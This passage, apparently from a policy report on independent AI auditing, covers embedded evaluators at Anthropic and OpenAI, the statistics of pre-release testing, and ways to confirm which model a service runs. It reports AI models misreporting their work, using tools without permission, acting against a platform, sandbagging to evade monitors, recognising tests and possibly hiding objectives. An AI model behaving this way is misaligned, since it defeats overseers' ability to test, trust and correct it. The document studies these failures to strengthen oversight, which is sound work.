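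Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, infeasible for now because the tools and organisations are missing. An auditor at AAL-3 would need logs with cryptographic proof of how the company trained each model, and software that detects undisclosed training. AAL-4 adds chips that can provide proof of what they are running, and inspection teams that share no dependencies. The dates in the table were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. Early 2027 is only weeks away, and none of the public arrangements described below comes close to AAL-3, which requires authority to examine any system or decision.

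Many of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and would gain from a rule requiring more audits. Even so, the paper's near-term recommendation is fairly modest, with AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 for the leading developers.

A deeper objection is that there may be too little to audit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, would rather have evaluators investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much evidence as possible. A high assurance level for a vague claim would indeed be worth little. Brundage and colleagues partly meet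 the objection by asking auditors to set their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. Ordinary auditing already works well enough for claims such as "we tested this model before release".

### Paying the auditors and auditing them

In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company it evaluates. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluations, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that the money should come from pooled or government funds, but that neither existed yet. It also acknowledged that there were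 no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

Who pays the auditor matters because an auditor paid by the developer can lose money by writing a harsh report. Suppose an auditor earns $10 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, writing it costs the auditor 0.4 × $50 million = $20 million in expected fees. If a softened report has a 10% chance of being exposed, the resulting scandal would have to cost the auditor more than $200 million before the harsh report made more financial sense.

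If a pooled fund chose and paid the auditor, a harsh report would hardly affect the auditor's income. If another body re-examined audits and raised the chance of discovering a softened report to 50%, a scandal costing just over $40 million would be enough to deter one. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on new ways to pay auditors. They also want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Whoever controls a pooled fund can still favour lenient auditors or underfund strict ones, but no single developer could punish an auditor by ending its contract.

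The paper also proposes an accreditation programme, with grades and specialities, and a nonprofit body to audit the auditors. The body would follow the model of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

One objection is that accreditation would fix methods too early, turn audits into box-ticking, and favour big consultancies that can afford the paperwork. The proposal acknowledges the risk of box-ticking. It would place the body outside government partly so that standards can change quickly, and it suggests letting small specialist groups work together on an audit. Another objection is that companies could capture the new body as well. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty over misconduct that included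 using stolen information about which of its audits the Oversight Board planned to inspect. Some of that information came from people who had moved from the board to KPMG. The case is a good argument for a waiting period before staff can make such a move. It is a weak argument against having a board, because the misconduct came to light and cost the firm money.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team now had "employee-like access", and compared the team to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*) and use company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto publication.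 Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

The lack of a veto was new. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR under earlier terms, which let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Readers could learn this only because the review was published. If Anthropic had blocked it, they would not have known it existed.

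METR then published two reports on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks on the main report, interviewing staff about fifteen times and studying internal data. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Faster progress leaves outside checkers less time to examine each model.

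In the other report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Two versions of Anthropic's August risk report show the value of inside access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the real figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An outsider with only the public report couldn't have known how close the figure was to two.

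Outsiders still can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact anything non-public and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, particularly in a report about the dangers of moving too fast, but it also suits the company's commercial interests. METR kept the right to reveal that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

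In a March review, METR (2026) read the full version of an earlier Anthropic risk report and told readers whether it agreed with the company's reasons for redacting the public version. A similar review of METR's November evidence by a second evaluator would be a further safeguard, because readers would no longer depend on one organisation's reading of it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

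One of the November reports disputed Anthropic's own account of its warning threshold, which is evidence against the idea that METR is too friendly to criticise the company. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. Midway through the work, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The comparison with bank examiners fails here because a bank can't cancel part of its own examination.

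The work at Anthropic also shows that an examiner can have one kind of deep access without another. METR had months on site, interviews and internal records, much as AAL-2 requires, but it neither requested nor received the chance to test unreleased models itself. It had done that kind of testing earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models.

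### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own safety training, or that of their successors, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

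The agreements give the four assessors different rights from those METR has had at Anthropic.

| Arrangement | Can the company stop or delay publication? | What can it redact? | What may the evaluator reveal about the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, on earlier terms | Yes, by veto | Any part | Disclosed the veto and that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
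| METR's November assessment at Anthropic | No veto | Anything non-public | That redactions took place, and whether findings depended on them |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No veto, but it can ask for a delay | Confidential information | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

A delay in publishing a finding can be justified. If an assessor finds a way round the safeguards against cyberattacks, the hospital is safer if OpenAI fixes the fault before criminals read about it. The delay should end when the company has fixed the fault or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. Otherwise a company could withhold an embarrassing finding until the model was out of date.

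Critics have mostly objected to the scope. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but considered it a retreat from the September pledge. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and they may well satisfy that looser pledge, in which companies agreed to work with independent outside evaluators.

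By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. The limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. If the pilot ends without an answer, Apollo's right to describe those limits should help prevent people from mistaking that for a clean result.

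### Regulators who can insist

A regulator can investigate a provider without its consent. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to use the AI Act's investigative powers over providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, and the European Commission can fine a provider that refuses or gives misleading answers. If these aren't enough to establish whether the provider is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access to the model through a developer interface, or access to the source code. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market.

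The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August, about three weeks after its power to make them took effect. These requests are a modest start, since the provider still writes the answers. But a false answer can lead to a fine, so the answers are more reliable than similar statements in a company's own safety report.

The office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. If they covered ten developers equally, each developer would get fewer than four people, while METR has placed six at Anthropic alone. The unit could do more by appointing outside experts, but it would often have to choose from the same small group of organisations that developers already work with. The rules on independence and waiting periods therefore matter to regulators too.

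A regulator may also publish its findings in less detail than METR does, because the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. This may be acceptable for the hospital patient, since an official who can restrict a dangerous model protects her better than a detailed report that nobody has to act on. A published report may be more useful to the small firm choosing a supplier.

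Outsiders can learn much less about the US arrangement for testing models before release, because its tests are classified and its framework is unpublished. There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer could train a model to do well on published questions, and hackers might learn from a detailed test of hacking skill.

That argument doesn't apply to the rest of the procedure. The government could publish who makes the decision, how long it can take, what kind of result leads to a request for changes, and how a developer can challenge it, without revealing any test questions. While those terms stay secret, the letting-agent firm can't plan for a delay to the model it depends on. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials treat competing developers alike, or whether a released model passed its tests or the government let the deadline pass. Even in METR's heavily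 redacted November assessment, readers can see what kinds of evidence are missing.

### Signs of a captured or excluded checker

Financial ties are the easiest sign of capture to look for. An auditor that earns a large share of its income from one developer, or whose parent company sells that developer's products, has a reason to go easy on that developer even if its staff are scrupulous. Job offers can have the same effect. During METR's work at Anthropic, the company offered a job to one member of METR's team, who declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Because so many people in the field know each other, a checker that never discloses such conflicts is probably not looking hard for them.

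Over several years, an independent evaluator should sometimes disagree with the company on a point that matters, as METR did in May and again in November. A long run of agreement might mean that the company is excellent or that the evaluator merely confirmed tests the company had selected, so it helps to know who chose the questions and methods. It helps even more if another team can repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said of the METR arrangement that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

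When a company excludes an evaluator, it often does so gradually, after announcing generous access. It may narrow the scope once work has begun, or decline the requests that matter most to the conclusion. It may also withhold the model until days before release, when acting on a bad result would be expensive. Readers can see these restrictions if the evaluator's report lists what it asked for and didn't get.

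Some pressure leaves no such record. METR noted that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's own future access to companies. An evaluator worried about this might soften a sentence without being asked, and neither the company nor the reader would know.

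## Testing a system before release, and what a passed test shows

Company evaluators and outside officials both rely heavily on behavioural tests. The tester gives the system tasks, counts how often it does something harmful, and compares the count with a limit. A failed test can be strong evidence that a system is dangerous, but a passed test is usually weaker evidence that it is safe. How strong that evidence is depends on how many tests the tester ran and how closely they resembled real use.

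### Designing the test

The provider of the chatbot that the distressed man talks to late at night might want to know whether a new version will go along with users' delusions.

The tester first has to define the harm precisely enough that two people reading the same conversation would usually agree on whether it occurred. "Unsafe for vulnerable users" is too vague to score. "Agrees with a user who says his neighbours are sending him coded messages" is clear but narrow, so the tester would need dozens of such definitions to cover the ways such a conversation can go wrong.

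The tester then needs test cases with long conversations, because this harm builds up over weeks and tests of single messages would miss most of it. Actors could play the user, but using another AI model would be much cheaper. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released on 3 September, lists mental health tests with simulated users.

The tester should set both the limit and the number of attempts before seeing any results. A system that fails in one conversation in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 conversations without a failure. If its developer makes trivial changes and retakes the test with new cases each time, the system has a better than 50% chance of passing within 14 attempts. A reader who sees only the pass would be badly misled, so the report should list every attempt.

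The test should run the system as people will use it, with the same filters, memory and hidden instructions. The letting-agent firm adds its own instructions to the developer's model, and tenants ask about evictions and broken boilers, so the developer's results cover only part of what the firm is selling. The firm needs its own test, even if it can afford only a few hundred cases.

A provider's staff often use a system months before the public does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a check on GPT-6 Astra's alignment that could block the model from internal use. Alignment here means how well the model does what people would want. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also treats internal use as a stage with its own tests.

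Finally, the tester reports the number of tests and failures, the range of failure rates consistent with those results, and the conditions under which the finding holds. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when one of those conditions no longer holds, for instance when the provider substitutes another model. They warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

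### The arithmetic of rare harms

Suppose a system fails at a true rate *p* and the tests are independent of each other. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, this gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n*, or about 3/*n*. So 3,000 tests without a failure are still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of one in 1,000.

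That may be good enough for a product with a few hundred users. In *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. A harm that affects one in a million of them each week would affect 1,200 people a week. The table assumes that each test accurately reproduces one user's week.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they allow | People harmed each week at that rate, among 1.2 billion |
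|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 12 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,200 |

These are upper limits, and the true numbers could be far lower or zero. But a real test usually covers much less than a week of use. If a typical user has 20 conversations a week and each test is a single conversation, the tester must run 60 million tests without a failure to reach the bottom row.

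Testers need far fewer tests if they simulate only the situations in which the harm can occur. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in a crisis like the distressed man's in any given week, and only such users can suffer this harm. If each test reproduces a week of crisis conversations, 3,000 tests without harm put the weekly rate below one in 1,000 among those users and below one in a million among all users. Without this focus, the same result would take 3 million tests. But the result depends on an estimate of how common such crises are and on how closely the simulated crises resemble real ones, and both the estimate and the resemblance may be poor.

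A rule that allows no failures also rejects some good systems. With a limit of one failure in 1,000 and 3,000 tests, a system that fails only once in 10,000 would still be rejected about 26% of the time. If the tester instead runs 4,750 tests and allows one failure, the protection against bad systems is the same, but only about 8% of these good systems are rejected. That difference might matter a lot to a small developer, since each rejection delays its product.

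### Why test cases differ from real use

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tester draws cases at random from the situations the system will face. Testers rarely do this, often for good reasons. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real use and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Hard cases expose faults faster than ordinary ones, but the failure rate on them differs from the rate an ordinary user would see. It could also be higher or lower than the rate for a user whose problems the testers didn't anticipate.

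Test cases also tend to resemble one another. If a tester writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, the tester can truthfully report 3,000 tests. But if the system handles all versions of a scenario in much the same way, the evidence is closer to that from 30 independent tests, and a system that passes all 30 could still have a failure rate of 10%.

Past conversations are more varied, but they show what people asked an older product to do, and people start asking for new things when a new model can do more.

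An average failure rate is an even poorer guide to the hospital patient's risk, because criminals choose their requests to find failures. If one phrasing in 1,000 gets past a model's safeguards, a criminal who tries 3,000 at random has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and one who learns from each refusal will need fewer tries. The provider may notice the attempts and close the account, but that protection comes from monitoring after release.

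Two results for GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice of test cases can matter. After the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents acted against the platform, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reported that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the product, and that GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI also simulated the new model's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

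Halving serious misbehaviour is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than a fall from 48% to zero. The two tests measured different things, so the results may be consistent. OpenAI's training may also have worked best on the kind of failure that had just embarrassed the company. The 0% is more reassuring if it comes from many runs. Even if none of 100 independent runs failed, the true rate could still be 3%.

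The simulation is probably the better guide to everyday behaviour because its cases came from real work. But those cases came from OpenAI's staff, who are unlikely to use a model the way a letting agent or a man in distress does.

### Models that recognise a test

Even with a perfect sample of tasks, a test can mislead, because a model can behave differently when its surroundings look like a test. Test environments often have giveaways, such as invented company names, suspiciously tidy files or a forbidden shortcut left in plain view. The change in behaviour can distort the result even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. If training rewards careful behaviour in settings that look graded, the model may be less careful elsewhere.

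The AI news outlet Transformer described GPT-6 Astra as "remarkably aware of being evaluated" and raised the concern that the model might be pretending to behave well in order to pass. OpenAI's system card covers how often the model reasoned about being graded. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without them noticing. This shows that the model is able to do so, but is poor evidence that it tends to. Overall, GPT-6 Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests.

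A clean test record can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so a clean record allows for a failure rate as high as one in 100, instead of one in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, a clean record provides no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. Testers can count how often the model mentions being tested, but they may miss cases in which it recognises a test without mentioning it.

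A model that recognises a test may behave just as well when there is no test, so recognition doesn't prove pretence. Testers can look for a difference in behaviour by changing the set-up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tested GPT-6 Astra in its own simulations. When it was unclear whether the model was allowed to use the internet, it took malicious actions up to 12% of the time. An evaluator who had seen only the 0% from OpenAI's test would have had a very different impression of the model.

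Another way to check a test is to use it to make a forecast. OpenAI used its Codex simulation to predict how often the model would misbehave in internal use. If monitoring later finds much more misbehaviour than predicted, the simulation was a poor guide, whether because the model recognised that it was in a simulation or for another reason.

### Can tests verify what the laws ask for?

The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) argues that no improvement in behavioural testing can fully solve this problem. According to the paper, laws and codes now call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will resist loss of control, and has limits on the catastrophic harm it can do. Behavioural tests record only what a model does during the test. A model that hides an objective throughout testing leaves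 the same record as a model that has none, however long the testing lasts.

The paper accepts that tests can measure bias and reliability within stated limits, and can show that a model has a particular ability. It singles out AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit, because the toolkit's claims are mostly limited to these.

The argument holds for a model that hides perfectly, but most of the practical disagreement is about models that don't. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that such a model would reveal it in one test in 1,000. After 3,000 clean tests, the evaluator should put the chance at about 0.5%. If the model would never reveal it, the chance stays at 10%. The better current models can hide, the less clean tests show. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that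 frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

The paper is less convincing about what the laws demand. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their risk assessments, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu infer the need for such proof from what they think a meaningful risk assessment would require, and they acknowledge that a developer can comply with SB 53 without settling whether its model has hidden objectives. Of the 21 laws, standards and voluntary codes they reviewed, they checked only four against the original texts. SB 53 was one of the four, yet the paper wrongly says it has no civil penalties. These problems don't affect their argument about concealment, but they make the word "demands" in the title too strong. The more realistic danger is that officials and customers will take a company's compliance as proof of something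 the law doesn't require it to prove.

The proposed remedy is to add evidence from inside the model. An evaluator would train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a property from the values the model computes. The evaluator would then alter some of those values to see whether the model's behaviour changes, and compare the model before and after its safety training. An independent body would set the pass mark in advance, and the evaluator would publish the result whatever it was.

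In one experiment, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another, teams with tools for examining a model's internals did better at finding a hidden objective than a team without access to the training data, so the data may have helped as much as the tools.

Seth and Sankarapu concede that a probe can give repeatable results and still measure the wrong thing, and that a provider could train a model to satisfy it. They also consider the full set of checks currently infeasible for the largest models. They therefore propose a voluntary pilot. If it fails, they say, governments should narrow the safety claims they ask developers to support.

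The best reply to the paper is that governments should do this anyway. The hospital patient needs the model to be unable to help attack the hospital, whatever its objectives are. A provider can limit which tools and networks a model can reach and have another system check its actions. Testers can then instruct the model to try to break those limits and see whether they hold. Researchers call this approach AI control. Testing the safeguards is hard but possible, unlike determining the model's objectives.

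Seth and Sankarapu answer that control reduces risk only as long as the safeguards hold, and that some laws concern the model itself. Legislators can change those laws, so the point about safeguards is more serious, especially because a model that holds back when testers tell it to attack would make weak safeguards look strong. Control still seems the better basis for a rule today, because outsiders can try to break a safeguard with existing methods. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, over two to three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden-objective failures before release without looking inside the model.

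### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a frontier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of test results (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, The Wall Street Journal, 28 September 2026). It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

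Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. At the letting-agent firm, an assistant with these faults might tell a tenant it had booked a plumber when it hadn't, or book one at the landlord's expense without asking.

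According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Outsiders could therefore establish that OpenAI had cancelled the launch and that a named executive had given specific reasons. Other news stories added less confirmation than they might seem to, because CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relied on the Journal's report, and IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) also relied on other outlets.

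Outsiders could not check OpenAI's judgment. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said OpenAI had not publicly defined the terms it used for the model's faults, and called for a way to find out how companies make such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. An outsider would need the failure rates, the number of tests, the limit, and evidence that OpenAI had set the limit beforehand to judge whether the decision was right. SB 53 is little help because it requires a public summary only when a developer releases a model.

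OpenAI's explanation is still fairly credible. A company has little to gain from inventing a fault in its own flagship product, although citing safety can earn praise and might hide other reasons for a delay. The case is good evidence that testing before release can keep a faulty model from the public. But GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved during the tests, where OpenAI could see it, so the case is poor evidence about whether tests can catch a model that hides its faults.

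OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Barez had warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix its cause. The most useful evidence about the new model would therefore come from tests that OpenAI did not use while fixing the old one.

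## Confirming that the system in use is the one that was tested

A test result protects users only if the model that answers them is the one that passed the test, with the same instructions and safeguards. Customers can rarely tell whether it is. The letting-agent firm might test its assistant on a few hundred tenants' questions in March and not know in June whether the same model is still answering.

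The system in use often differs from the one that was tested, for ordinary reasons. The provider updates the model, or an engineer rewrites the hidden instructions or changes a filter. To save money, the provider may switch to a compressed version, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that when a model is busy, a provider may send some requests to a different model. Bugs can also change how the system behaves. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe in *DiFR* a fault in Anthropic's serving software that went undetected for weeks. It stopped the model from choosing its most likely words, so some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back.

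Some substitutions look less innocent. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested three services in depth, with eight advertised models on each. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers failed a check against the advertised model's known response patterns. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. This drop shows that customers weren't getting the performance they paid for, but it doesn't prove which model they got instead.

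### Version records and hashes

The cheapest remedy is a version record built on cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one digit gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

The tester computes hashes of the weights, the hidden instructions, the filter settings and the serving software, and lists them in the test report. The provider computes them again whenever it puts a version into use, and stores the results in its logs. An examiner can compare the two lists. The provider can publish the hashes without revealing the files, and the method costs almost nothing for a model of any size.

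The weakness of comparing hashes is that the examiner has to trust the provider to hash the files in use. A dishonest provider can publish the hash of the tested model and serve a different model. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because correcting a typo in the instructions and deleting the paragraph about suicidal users both change the hash.

A version record might still be enough for the woman applying to the accounts department. If the vendor had to store the tool's hash with every score, an equality body could check whether the audited version had scored her. Falsifying those records would be much riskier for the vendor than failing to disclose an update.

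### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation replaces the provider's assurance with a signed statement from a chip. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip hashes the software it loads there and signs the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer controls. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature.

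Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to link a test result to the answers that users later receive:

1. The provider sends its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends its encrypted test questions and code. Neither can see what the other sent.
2. The enclave runs the test. It signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, the questions and the code to the score, and publishes the statement in a public log.
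3. When a user asks a question, an enclave loads the model and compares its hash with the log. If they differ, it stops. Otherwise it returns the answer with a signed statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the test score.

The user can keep that last statement and show it to a regulator. The distressed man's family, for example, could prove which model had encouraged him and what safety score it had at the time.

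The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip without an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics chip.

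Most of that penalty came from the ordinary processors. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model of the same size on an Nvidia H100, a graphics chip with its own secure mode. With 64 requests at once, secure mode reduced output by less than 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second. With a single request, the loss was about 15%. A commercial service could tolerate either loss. Running the largest models securely was a harder problem in 2025. They need many graphics chips, and Schnabl and colleagues noted that the secure mode did not yet work across several.

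Users of attestation have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever checked the software inside the enclave. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Attestation also doesn't cover filters or instructions that the provider applies outside the enclave.

The protocol also lets a provider test a compressed model and then serve the full model, with a signed statement that the compressed one was made from it. This leaves a gap, because the two can behave differently. In the prototype's general-knowledge test, the compressed model got 51% of the questions right and the full model 59%, although their set-ups also differed in other ways. Attestation also can't improve a weak test. If Seth and Sankarapu are right that behavioural tests can't rule out hidden objectives, a signed test result can't rule them out either.

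### Comparing a service's answers with a reference model

Both instruments need the provider's help. An outsider with a trusted copy of the model can instead send the same prompts to the service and the copy, then compare the answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a statistical test. In its main version, the tester takes 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a passage from Wikipedia, and collects an average of ten answers per prompt from the service and ten from the copy. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character or token. The tester then computes:

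*D* = (average similarity within the service's answers) + (average similarity within the copy's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model, *D* should be close to zero. To find out how large *D* can get by chance, the tester computes it many times for pairs of sets that both come from the copy.

In simulations the test caught compressed or otherwise altered models 77% of the time (the median across types of change). Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. It flagged 11 of them, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. One company's version of Llama 3 differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 did. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, whose services all passed. The paper states that none of the companies saw the results before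 publication.)

A provider can defeat this test by substituting another model for only some answers. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20% of answers from a compressed model with 80% from the original, the test did no better than chance. Simpler methods were worse. Asking a model its name revealed at most its family, and classifiers trained to distinguish a compressed model's writing from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

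The need for a trusted copy is a more basic limit. Outsiders can download Llama, but not the closed models that many products use. The letting-agent firm could still save a batch of answers on the day it tests its assistant and compare new answers with them each month. That would show whether something had changed, but not whether the assistant was using the advertised model to begin with.

### How many checks it takes

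Suppose a provider sends 5% of requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper substitute, and that a check always recognises a substitute when it meets one. The arithmetic is the same as for rare failures in testing. The chance that all *n* checks miss, 0.95^*n*, has to fall to 0.05:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

So 59 checks are enough, however many millions of requests the service handles.

Real checks are less reliable. If each one recognises a substitute only half the time, the auditor needs 119 checks. False alarms are a bigger problem. If a check wrongly flags 1% of genuine answers, 59 checks of an honest provider have a 45% chance of producing at least one flag, so an auditor can't accuse a provider on the basis of a single flagged answer.

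Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, show how far practice is from the ideal. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as how much randomness to allow in choosing words, and rarely publish them. A good test has to accept all of these and still notice a few answers from another model. The method scores each answer by running a copy of the advertised model over it:

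*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A token's surprise is high when the copy would have given it a low probability. The auditor adjusts the copy's randomness setting until the scores of the whole batch centre on zero, which removes most of the differences that have honest causes. The auditor then counts the answers with *z* above 3 and flags the service if there are more than an honest service would plausibly produce. In the experiments, the limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

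The researchers tried the method on 26 services that appeared to be honest and ran one of two open models, with 27 and 31 billion weights. The false-alarm rate was below 1% for 23 of the services and 6.9% for the worst. The researchers then mixed in answers from substitute models, in 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the method caught the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations. At 5% substitution, the median detection rate was only 55%. About ten of the 200 answers come from the substitute at that level, and not all of them look strange enough to count. Perfect checks on all 200 answers would almost certainly catch the substitute.

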